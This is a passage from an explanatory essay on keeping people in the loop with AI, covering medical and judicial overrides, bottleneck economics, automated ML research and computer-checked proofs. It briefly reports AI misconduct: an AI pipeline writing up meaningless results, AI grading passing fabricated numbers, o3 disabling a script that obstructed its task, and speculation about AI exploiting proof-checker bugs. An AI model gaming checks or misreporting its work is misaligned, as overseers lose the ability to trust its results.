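At the higher overlap, the AI's new information could improve the doctor's decisions by 0.200 − 0.108 = 0.092. The doctor loses 0.115 − 0.108 = 0.007 of that by misusing the information, which leaves a gain of 0.085. But even an ideal reasoner improves on the AI by only 0.003, so losing 0.007 makes the doctor's decisions worse than the AI's alone.

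A doctor who reasons ideally never does worse than the AI, because they can always ignore their own evidence and copy the AI's answer. As long as the doctor knows something the AI doesn't, giving their own evidence some small weight will improve the answer. In the example with 16 shared clues, the right weight on the doctor's own estimate is about 13%. A doctor who overlooks the overlap counts the shared clues twice and gives it 31%.

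To give the AI's answer the right weight, a doctor would need not only modesty but also knowledge of how accurate both of them are and how often they go wrong together. Few people have records that show this. The doctor also may not be able to see when the AI's answer depends on their own. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the transcripts suggested that GPT-4 relied on the doctor's diagnosis when it had already seen it, although it had been instructed to analyse the case independently. When an AI copies part of the doctor's answer, its agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right than it appears.

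In the model, a weak AI also makes a person's decisions worse than they would be alone if it draws more than half of its evidence from what the person already knows. Once the AI is good enough, it does better without a person who overlooks this overlap in evidence. With an overlap of 0.25, the doctor in the example improves the decisions of an AI with a precision of 8, but makes them worse once the precision passes about 10.7.

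Amin and colleagues describe automation as eventually unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. That conclusion also assumes that the person's evidence stays the same. A doctor who talked to patients instead of rereading the AI's scans might reduce the overlap between their evidence and the AI's, and become useful again.

### Overruling algorithms at work

People at work often have information that the software lacks, so they might do better than doctors reading typed cases. Three studies of professionals have tested this.

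*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire anyone they liked. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer. This was valuable because new workers received weeks of paid training, and half of all workers left within 99 days.

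Managers often made exceptions, such as hiring an applicant the test rated yellow when one rated green was available. If they did this only when they had information that the test missed, managers who made more exceptions should have hired better workers. Instead, workers stayed in the job 6–7% less time for each standard deviation increase in their manager's exception rate.

This wasn't an experiment, and some apparent exceptions may not have been real, because the data don't show whether a green applicant had already turned the job down. So Hoffman and colleagues also looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and hired later. Of these, green applicants stayed about 14% longer, and yellow applicants about 12% longer, than the red applicants hired ahead of them. There was also no sign that managers had accepted shorter stays in exchange for higher productivity, since the workers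 they hired as exceptions weren't noticeably more productive. Personal judgement may be worth more in more skilled jobs, or where managers supervise the people they hire.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail decisions in a large American city, where an algorithm predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested for a new crime, and recommended whether to release them. Judges could overrule it.

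A stricter judge will see less misconduct simply by releasing fewer people, so to make the test fair, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 defendants in 100, they estimated how the 80 whom the algorithm rated safest would have behaved. Nobody can observe what a person in jail would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so lenient judges released many people like those whom strict judges detained. Angelova and colleagues used the behaviour of those released to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved.

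The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better to choose their overrides by tossing a coin. This is strong evidence that private information alone does not make a human checker useful, because these judges had plenty of it and most used it badly. For example, after hearing a case in which somebody on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, the weaker judges became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants.

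The remaining 10% of judges were both fairer and more accurate than the algorithm. They overruled it about as often as their colleagues, and in similar-looking cases, so they seem to have done better because of other things they noticed. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. A court might therefore do best to let only judges with a good record of overrides overrule the algorithm, although it would need many cases to tell skill from luck.

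Public pressure can change judges' decisions without making them much better. In a later paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), the same researchers found that judges followed advice to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before an election, with little change in misconduct. The way software presents a prediction also matters. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes how judges changed their bail decisions when they began to receive a recommendation, even though the underlying predictions were the same.

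These results apply to bail because the law gives judges one narrow aim there, preventing missed court dates and new crimes. When a decision-maker must balance several aims, an override that looks like an error by one measure may be right by another.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues) reports an experiment that tested separately how AI predictions and contextual information affect professional radiologists' performance. Seeing the AI's predictions didn't improve it on average, but seeing contextual information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, which is the mistake in the dosing example.

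### Splitting the work instead of sharing it

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is best to send each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI advice. This is like the benefit office's escalation scheme, except that the person who receives a difficult case doesn't see the software's answer. Hiding the answer prevents automation bias and double counting, but it also withholds any useful information the answer contains.

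Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol also recommend separate roles for people and AI in radiology, according to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*. They describe the field as stuck between "distrust and dependence", and they don't think complete automation is the answer. The 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues offers some support for separate roles, since pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. But the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways, so the effect of dividing it needs direct testing.

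Alternatively, people could supply information and software could decide how much weight to give it. A doctor could examine the patient and record what they found before seeing the AI's opinion, and a formula could then give that finding its 13% weight. Combining the two well is difficult even with software. Amin and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that, except under restrictive conditions, no method of combining two sources can reliably improve on both without data on how their predictions vary together. A hospital that wanted such a formula would have to record what its doctors concluded on their own, what the AI concluded, and what turned out to be true. Its doctors would therefore have to keep judging some cases without the AI, even after it had become more accurate than they are.

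## How much does one remaining human step slow the whole?

Having a person check an AI's work takes time, even when the check improves the result. That time becomes a larger share of the total as the other steps speed up. Suppose a process takes ten hours, nine for work and one for human review. If software does the work 100 times faster, the nine hours shrink to 0.09 and the whole process takes 1.09 hours. The process is then 9.2 times faster, and the review takes up 92% of the time.

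Faster software can then add very little. Making the work another 100 times faster would raise the overall speed-up from 9.2 times to just under 10, and it can't pass 10 while the review still takes an hour. Removing the review would now speed up the process far more than it would have at the start, when it would have cut ten hours to nine. It would cut the current 1.09 hours to 0.09, making the process 12 times faster.

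Ten reviewers get through ten times as many cases as one, so a benefit office can clear a backlog by hiring more reviewers if it is willing to pay. But each case still takes 1.09 hours, which matters to a patient who needs a diagnosis at once.

Software can also take over part of the review. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models AI research, distinguishes progress that gets more work out of the same computers from progress that shrinks the share of tasks only people can do. If software took over half of the review in the ten-hour process, at the same hundredfold speed, the whole process would run at 16.8 times its original speed. Speeding up only the other nine hours could not make it more than ten times as fast.

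### Tasks that can't replace one another

Economists study this problem with the *elasticity of substitution* (σ), which measures how readily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. When σ is 0, the firm needs the inputs in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When σ is below 1, each input is essential, and adding more of one while the other stays fixed can raise output only up to a ceiling, but there is no ceiling when σ is 1 or above.

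Suppose output depends equally on two tasks, and *a* and *b* are the amounts of each that get done. If σ = 0.5, then

output = 1 ÷ (1/*a* + 1/*b*).

When *a* and *b* are both 2, output is 1. Raising *a* to 20 increases output to 1.82, and raising it without limit increases output only to 2, the same as doubling both *a* and *b*. The ten-hour process follows the same formula because the times of its two steps add up, but the work has nine times as much weight as the review.

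The gain from automating one task depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ). At σ = 0.3, even an unlimited supply of one task raises output by only 35%. At σ = 1, a hundredfold increase in one task raises output tenfold, and further increases keep raising it without limit.

### How much past growth came from automation?

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply this idea to the American economy. They treat production as a long list of tasks. Firms assign each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper, but the tasks can't easily replace one another (σ = 0.3). The approach builds on work by Aghion, Jones and Jones, who suggested that whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve" may limit growth.

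In this model, even astonishing progress on some tasks has modest effects. If machines become infinitely good at tasks that make up a share *s* of the economy, total output grows by a factor of

(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software is about 2% of US GDP, so an infinite amount of software would make the country less than 1% richer. Infinite automation of all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of GDP, would raise output by less than a fifth. A later essay by Jones reaches a similar result from different assumptions. It finds that replacing half of all economic inputs raises GDP by 19%, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026).

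The calculation holds output from all other tasks constant, as if none of the millions of office workers who would lose their jobs retrained as nurses or electricians. If some did, the gain would be larger.

Automation looks much more important over the long run. Between 1950 and 2023, productivity in American private business grew by about 1.2% a year, not counting growth from extra machines and hours of work. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of this growth would have disappeared if firms had kept improving their machines but used them only for tasks machines already did in 1950. A cloth maker's looms might have improved every year, but weaving would soon have cost so little that better looms saved almost nothing. Moving more tasks to machines raised productivity because machines improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

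Yet the switch itself contributes nothing to growth in their model. A firm replaces a worker when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so it saves no money at first and gains only as the machine keeps improving. A rule that requires a person in the loop therefore costs almost nothing when it first makes a difference. It can become expensive without anybody changing it, because a machine that improves 3.6 points a year faster doubles its advantage in about 20 years.

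### How firm are these numbers?

The 87% figure depends on how quickly machines took over tasks, which nobody had recorded. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate this rather than hire a team of research assistants, which they thought would be a major undertaking. The tool listed essential tasks in each industry and estimated the share that machines did in each decade. For private business, the share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023.

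They call this step "heroic", and the result is very sensitive to it. If tasks moved to machines at half the rate ChatGPT estimated, the gap between machine and human improvement falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, but they give no figure for the lost growth. Lowering σ to 0.1 reduces the 87% to 57%. In February, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) summarised their answer as "around half". They warn in the March draft that its numbers may also change. The evidence supports the claim that automation caused a good deal of past growth, but it doesn't support a precise percentage.

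The model also makes several simplifying assumptions:

- The list of tasks never changes, and a new invention is only a better way to do an old task.
- Firms tend to automate the tasks on which human labour is most expensive.
- No task ever goes back from machines to people.
- In the forecasts, people get better at each task by 0.5% a year, a figure that Jones and Tonetti chose by "introspection".

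Their evidence for a low elasticity is better. Most studies of how easily machines replace labour find values below 1, and one survey of that research puts the average at 0.3. Computers also became much more powerful after 2000, while their share of national income fell from about 4.3% to 3.0%. The model predicts such a fall when a task becomes abundant but can't substitute for the others.

### Slow growth, or an explosion in 2060?

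Jones and Tonetti also use the model to project future growth. Automation helps people find new ideas, and new ideas lead to more automation, so growth speeds up. If machines keep improving at the historical rate for private business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be if growth stayed constant.

If machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth would pass 6% by 2030 and approach 10% by 2040. Income would become infinite around 2060, once machines had taken over the last human tasks. No real economy could do that, since AI can't create more land, as Conversable Economist points out, but the result shows how much the last few tasks hold back growth. *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones's (2026) slides for a talk in May, raises the 2040 figure to 13%.

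Growth does not explode in either scenario if people must always do 3% of the tasks. It eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. In the slower scenario, economies with and without this permanent human share look the same for about 75 years, so no one could use economic statistics during that time to tell which path the world was on.

### Redesigning or dropping the slow step

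Critics of the model doubt that human tasks would delay progress for so long. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model spreads innovation across all tasks in a fixed pattern. In practice, inventors have the most to gain from working on the tasks that hold up the rest. A company whose contracts all wait for one lawyer will look first for software that does that lawyer's job.

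Coey also suggests treating AI agents as digital workers, whose numbers can grow much faster than the human population. The model already lets machines replace people in any task, so this would mainly make automation faster. Coey's suggestion to include people working together with AI would make a bigger difference. Jones and Tonetti assume that either a person or a machine does each task alone, but many people now work on a task with AI. If a lawyer using AI reads contracts three times as fast, the human step speeds up even though a person still does it. Coey concedes that proposing such changes is much easier than building them into a model.

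The blogger Bayesian Investor goes further and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. Jones and Tonetti mention jobs that people will probably still do for several decades, such as rewiring an old building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor predicts that general-purpose robots will arrive by about 2030 and let AI do better than people at any of these jobs that growth requires. The blogger thinks society can leave the rest to people without slowing growth. After that, things like energy would limit growth.

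Most of the disagreement comes from the forecast of when robots will arrive. Whether leftover human tasks slow growth depends on what growth means. If it means making more goods, a nurse who sits with a patient all night doesn't slow it. But if machines make goods almost free, people may spend most of their money on the few things still scarce, including that nurse's time. Human care would then make up a large part of the economy, and it would still improve slowly.

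The critics are right that a slow step can be changed. If the firm in the ten-hour example checked only one case in 20, as a police force could with its summaries, the average time would fall to 0.14 hours, 71 times faster than the original process. But some offices aren't free to make such a change. Where EU law requires two people to confirm a face match, for example, better software can't remove the step unless the law changes.

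### Are people the slowest step?

Taking a person out helps only as much as the next-slowest step allows. Suppose one of the nine hours of work is a laboratory test that can't be sped up. After software makes everything else a hundred times as fast, the process takes 2.08 hours: an hour for the test, an hour for the review and 0.08 hours for the rest. Removing the reviewer would then make the process less than twice as fast, instead of the 12 times as fast it would be if software could speed up the test too. The cells in Amodei's example, which grow at their own pace, would limit the gain in the same way.

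People are clearly a slow step in much office work. Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026) argues that checking can cancel out some or all of the time AI saves there. In AI research, however, the scarcest input may be computing power, or *compute*. Researchers test ideas by training models, which ties up expensive chips, so replacing every researcher with an AI that can work nonstop might just lengthen the queue for those chips.

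Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much faster AI software could improve with unlimited thinking (by people or AI) but a fixed amount of compute. It treats thinking and compute as equally important inputs. The maximum speedup is 2 to the power of σ/(1 − σ), as in the two-task example.

| Elasticity of substitution | Fastest possible progress, compared with today |
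|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | about 6 times |
| 0.83 | about 30 times |
| 0.87 | about 100 times |
| 1 | no limit |

Estimates from the rest of the economy imply ceilings between about 2 and 100. Forethought thinks most of these are too low for AI research and the true ceiling is probably above 30. One reason is that the estimates come from places where the ratio of workers to machines varied by a factor of about two, while AI could multiply the amount of thinking by thousands. The estimates also cover only extra workers, not cleverer or faster ones. Brilliant researchers could design smaller experiments and stop failing ones early, whereas a brilliant workforce can't do much to speed up a washing-machine factory. Firms also reorganise over time to use whatever is plentiful, and fast AI workers might do this in days.

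Forethought also argues that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. A sceptic could answer that researchers learn much only from experiments close in size to the largest models, which keep getting bigger. Forethought replies that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years without slowing progress. This is a good reply, but some leading companies were also doubling or tripling their staff each year for part of that time, which may have hidden the effect of the shortage.

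Its argument that a ceiling below 10 is implausible is weaker because it rests on intuition, though one informed by conversations with AI researchers. Forethought itself is unsure, and gives a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone could, within a year, produce gains equivalent to at least 100,000 times more training compute.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much thinking in all. They guessed that progress might be 2 to 20 times faster, and most saw the time experiments take to run as the main obstacle. One said experiments were already waiting for compute. Another warned that some methods work only at large scale, so many small tests can't always replace a big one.

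The five researchers' guesses are consistent with a wide range of ceilings on the speedup. By Forethought's formula, 900 times as much thinking would speed up progress about twofold at an elasticity of 0.5 and about tenfold at 0.83. The comparison is rough because the researchers assumed that compute would keep growing as usual. Forethought found the researchers through its own contacts and warns that their views best represent people who expect fast progress.

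Data from AI companies haven't settled the matter. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how four companies changed their mix of staff and chips as computing got cheaper relative to wages. When they measured compute directly, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that limited compute puts no ceiling on progress. When they accounted for experiments growing with the largest models, the estimate was roughly zero, which means that extra thinking is useless without more experiments. They had only 27 observations, and had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training.

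In September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues) still described the evidence on compute as mixed and added that a single training run can take three months or more. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August. If people keep withdrawing from this work, chips and training time will cause more of the remaining delay, and removing the last researchers will save less time.

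Acceleration could also be temporary. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe a "growth spurt" in which AI improves one of two algorithms that a system needs. If the system's total compute is the sum of what the two algorithms use, overall efficiency follows the formula from the two-task example, and progress stalls once the unimproved algorithm uses most of the compute. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. AI might therefore speed up its own development for a while without doing nearly as much for the rest of the economy.

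### Why the slowest step is also the most valuable

In the weak-link model, a firm has the strongest reason to remove a person when a good person is worth most. In the original ten-hour process, a reviewer who worked twice as fast would have saved half an hour. After software speeds up the rest of the work, the same reviewer cuts the total time from 1.09 hours to 0.59, and the firm gets 85% more done. The firm should pay a great deal for such a reviewer, and also for software that could do the reviewer's job.

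Jones says bottlenecks "earn high returns" because they are scarce. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them and they earn more. Jones says this is because radiologists do much more than read scans, so software that reads scans makes the rest of their work more valuable. He thinks automating 75% of a job's tasks can raise its pay, while automating all of them lowers it, as he expects will happen to Uber drivers.

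In the simulations, the owners of machines end up with all of the income if machines can eventually do every task, but workers end up with nearly all of it if people must always do 3% of the tasks.

None of this shows that a firm can drop a human step. In the two-task formula, if the second task is left undone, *b* is zero and so is output. Jones and Tonetti's firms never skip a task; they give it to a machine when the machine can do it more cheaply. The model therefore supports replacing a reviewer with software that does the reviewing. It supports abolishing the review only if the review wasn't essential, which the model doesn't determine. Jones also warns that weak links can make harm arrive sooner than benefits, because damage to one link may be enough to break the chain.

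Suppose the ten-hour process produces contracts. One in ten of the software's contracts has a serious flaw, and a human review reduces this to one in 100. (These figures are invented.) With the faster software, the firm produces the following every ten hours:

| | Contracts | Sound | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With review | 9.2 | 9.1 | 0.09 |
| Without review | 111 | 100 | 11 |

Dropping the review gives the firm 11 times as many sound contracts and about 120 times as many flawed ones. This is worthwhile unless the harm from a flawed contract is more than about eight times the benefit of a sound one. That conclusion also assumes clients want all 111 contracts. If they want only nine in that time, the reviewer can check them all, and dropping the review would save an hour on each contract but make flaws ten times as common.

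## Mathematics and machine-learning research with fewer people

The firm that produces contracts has to choose between speed and accuracy only because its reviewer is slow. If software could check a contract as well as the reviewer does, in a second and for almost nothing, the firm could have all 111 contracts with very few flaws. Mathematicians have such a checker for proofs, though nobody has one for contracts. Some machine-learning researchers have a rough equivalent, a single number that measures how well a model performs. If people can safely leave the loop in any field, they can probably do so in these.

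### One night of tuning

Karpathy spent months tuning the training of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by hand. In 2026 he let an AI agent take over for one night, and it found small adjustments he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*. Some of these adjustments affected one another, which makes them much easier for a systematic search to find than for a person. Karpathy concluded that researchers should take themselves out of the loop wherever they have an objective measure of success. He thinks researchers at the big AI companies trust their own intuition too much.

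A measure like this lets an agent change a setting, train the model, read the score, and keep the change if the score improves. It can do this all night without anyone approving each change, because a better score is the researcher's goal. GPT-2 is also small enough that each attempt costs little, so computing power was less of an obstacle than it is for research on the largest models.

Karpathy had already built the setup and spent months improving it, and the agent started from there. The overnight run is therefore good evidence that a persistent search can find improvements an expert has missed, but weaker evidence that the agent could have succeeded without his earlier work. Karpathy doubts that the gains will carry over smoothly to work that is harder to measure: "Anything that feels softer is, like, worse."

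### Research papers with and without guidance

Judging a whole research paper is much more subjective than measuring a training score. In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that takes an idea through 23 stages, from searching the literature to running experiments and writing the paper. They tested it on ten machine-learning topics in seven arrangements, which differed in how many stages received outside guidance. A paper had to score at least 5 out of 10 to be accepted.

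| Arrangement | Stages with guidance | Valid papers | Mean quality | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | 0 | 8 | 4.03 | 2 (25%) |
| Gate-Only | 3 | 10 | 5.03 | 5 (50%) |
| Pre-Experiment | 3 | 8 | 4.28 | 3 (37.5%) |
| Post-Experiment | 3 | 6 | 5.08 | 3 (50%) |
| CoPilot | 6 | 8 | 7.27 | 7 (87.5%) |
| Thorough | 8 | 7 | 4.86 | 3 (42.9%) |
| Step-by-Step | 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 5 (50%) |

CoPilot provided guidance on choosing the literature, forming hypotheses, designing the experiment, analysing the results, drafting the paper and judging its quality. Pre-Experiment covered only the first three stages, and Post-Experiment only the last three.

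Early guidance made the experiments feasible. On one topic, it cut an unmanageable 240 combinations of conditions to 60. Late guidance kept the paper's claims within what the system had measured, but it couldn't supply evidence that the experiments had failed to produce, which is why Post-Experiment had the fewest valid papers. Across all arrangements, most of the missing papers were ones the system refused to draft because it had no usable results.

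Liu and colleagues conclude that human guidance at a few important points is better than full automation or approval at every step. If they are right, that is a strong reason to keep people involved at those points.

### Real numbers that meant nothing

Topic T10 shows how a paper can pass an automatic check and still be worthless. The system had to compare methods of *cross-validation* to find which works best when data are scarce. Cross-validation estimates how well a model will do on new cases by training it on part of the data and testing it on the rest. The methods differ in how they choose which data to hold back for testing.

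Without guidance, the system tested eight methods and measured zero bias and zero variance for all of them. Eight methods are very unlikely to all be perfect, so the experiment had almost certainly gone wrong. The system wrote a complete paper anyway. One of its safeguards is meant to catch invented results by comparing the numbers in a paper with a record of what the experiments produced. The zeros passed this check because they matched the record.

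With CoPilot, the system received guidance to check that the methods gave different results, make sure the slowest one could finish in time, and claim only what the records supported. The second paper compared nine procedures, found differences between them and stated its limitations. It scored 8, compared with 4 for the first.

The system's own software flagged the identical results and the lack of variance, so a person wasn't needed to notice the meaningless zeros. But the run continued. A rule that stopped it at that point would have prevented the bad paper. This is another example of the codifier's curse, because developers who have a rule against a mistake no longer need an expert to catch it. Experts would still be useful for mistakes that no rule covers, but one example can't show how common those are.

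### How much the experiment can show

No people took part in the "human" arrangements. Liu and colleagues disclose in the appendix that the guidance came from a script of expert interventions written in advance. The experiment therefore tests whether good advice helps, but provides little evidence about whether a busy researcher would give it. The script for T10 also very closely matches the unguided run's failure. If whoever wrote the script already knew about that failure, the result exaggerates how much an expert would help on a new topic.

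The script also makes it harder to explain why Step-by-Step did so badly. Liu and colleagues say that each arrangement received the same guidance at the stages it covered. Step-by-Step covered all 23, so it should have received everything CoPilot did, plus approvals at 17 other stages. They suggest that the extra approvals added noise. Chance seems at least as good an explanation, because a script can't get tired and careless as a live reviewer might after 17 approvals, and it is hard to see how merely approving a stage could lower a paper's score by two points.

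The approvals clearly weren't much of a check. Liu and colleagues found that the abstract came before the title in all 20 papers they audited from Full-Auto and Step-by-Step. Anyone who read the first page would have noticed. Step-by-Step is therefore a fair test of nominal review but a poor one of careful review at every stage.

The sample is also small, at ten topics, and the acceptance rates leave out topics without a valid paper. Out of all ten, CoPilot produced an acceptable paper on seven, Step-by-Step on five and Full-Auto on two. If all three were equally good, CoPilot would lead Full-Auto by this much by chance only about one time in 30, and Step-by-Step about one time in three.

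It is also unclear how much guidance CoPilot needed, because the main table lists 6 interventions for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step, but the text gives 19 and 29. CoPilot can pause for extra guidance when the system's confidence is low, which might explain some of the difference. If the text is right, CoPilot needed about two thirds as many interventions as Step-by-Step and would save much less of a person's time than the table implies.

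The scores of 4 and 8 for T10 also came from AI, in the system's own quality check, which was one of the stages where CoPilot supplied guidance. Another test gives a reason to distrust such grades. When Liu and colleagues switched off the safeguard against invented numbers, which checks a paper's numbers against a record, the number of accepted papers rose from three to five. They inspected those five by hand and found that three contained values no experiment had produced, so the safeguard had protected against fabrication better than the AI's grading did.

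Trying again without guidance also helped. When the system made three attempts at each topic and kept the best, mean quality rose from 4.03 to 5.62, about halfway to CoPilot's score and higher than Step-by-Step's. Each run costs $3 to $15 in model fees, so two more attempts cost at most $30, probably less than an hour of an expert's time. However, only three of the ten papers were accepted. The other seven scored below 5, so the accepted three must have averaged more than 7. CoPilot had only one attempt at each topic and might also have improved with three.

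### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a computer can replace the grader's opinion with a strict check. Mathematicians, and now AI systems, can write a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language that Microsoft first developed for checking software. A small part of Lean, the *kernel*, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules, so it rejects a proof that merely sounds convincing. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts this strict program with modern AI models, which are "fuzzy and statistical".

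The difference matters because AI now produces mathematics much faster than people can read it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, organised into 372 groups of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and each result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro.

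The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a wrong sign, as Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports. The mistake invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts. Lean would have rejected a step with the wrong sign, but according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), only about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the work to be correct or fixable, but worries about serious errors in the rest.

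If 42% of the 372 main results were checked by computer, about 216 were not. If a specialist needed 40 hours to check each of these (an invented figure), the work would take more than four years full-time, while the model took about three hours per result. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have released the verified manuscripts first. This would have delayed the other results, but saved mathematicians from spending time on mistakes that a computer could find.

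Writing a proof in Lean used to take so long that it was hardly a practical substitute for having a person check the proof. Since 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a project to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, on a five-year grant. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* describes how Anthropic's agents completed one in 11 days in September 2026. They wrote 13 million lines of code. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*, people gave only occasional high-level guidance, although several earlier attempts had failed.

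Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the company Axiom Math has since used agents to produce a computer-checked version of the Stacks Project, an open-source mathematics reference work of about 7,654 pages. Staff gave the agents only a loose structure and let them find their own tasks. An expert in Lean had to teach the agents good taste at first, but the company's chief executive says they have now learned it for themselves.

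AI can also check new results quickly, without a person having to review each step. OpenAI's model took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids, and another 17 hours to formalise and verify the solution, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

### Did it prove the right thing?

Lean itself can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made a very short, bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem appear correct. Lean's developers have fixed it. An AI trained to get its proofs accepted might learn to exploit a bug like this, much as the o3 model disabled a script that got in the way of its task.

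The best protection against a kernel bug is to check a proof with several kernels written by different people, because they are unlikely to share the same bug. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of the company's AI model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that several independent checkers accepted it, including some developed separately from Lean's main kernel.

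Even a perfect kernel can only confirm that a proof establishes the statement as written in the code. Suppose somebody wants to prove that an equation has no whole-number solution between 10 and 100, but accidentally types "above 100 and below 10". No number meets that condition, so the statement is trivially true, and Lean will correctly accept a useless proof.

A person has to check that the statement being proved is the intended one, but this is usually much easier than checking the proof. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library separately confirmed that Alpöge's code stated the Riemann hypothesis correctly. They could rely on definitions that mathematicians had already examined, and didn't have to follow the proof. This is a very efficient use of people's time, since a short statement can determine what millions of lines of code are meant to prove.

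Experts can still disagree about whether a statement is the right one. In October OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists confirmed that the Lean code matched the problem. Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the proof establishes existence only in a weak sense, which the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes unless the solution also proves further properties. Running Lean again wouldn't resolve this, because the disagreement is about what the problem requires.

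A second mismatch can arise between the Lean proof and the written paper that people are supposed to learn from. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate it with the claim that

*x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 ≥ 0 whenever *x* ≥ −1.

They gave ChatGPT a false proof, which factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². This is wrong because at *x* = 0 the original expression is 1 and the factorised one is −1. When they asked ChatGPT to write the same argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)², and Lean accepted the result. The claim is true, but anyone who took Lean's acceptance as confirmation of the original argument would have been wrong.

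OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper also doesn't fully match its Lean code. One bound in the paper depends on four extra derivatives (rates of change) of a function, while the closest result in the code needs five and is therefore weaker. Another bound differs in both its content and its proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem. OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs. So the theorem holds, but the paper still needs human readers or a separate check.

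Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve in every case. So no program can translate every text faithfully. The proof is much less informative about how often an AI would mistranslate an ordinary paper, and human translators make mistakes too.

### Does anyone need to understand it?

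Two weeks after OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes solution, mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was correct but had learned very little from it, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper was "not written for humans" and would need serious rewriting before it could help the field. The physicists who assessed the Yang–Mills result also said they didn't claim to fully understand its 1,147-page written proof.

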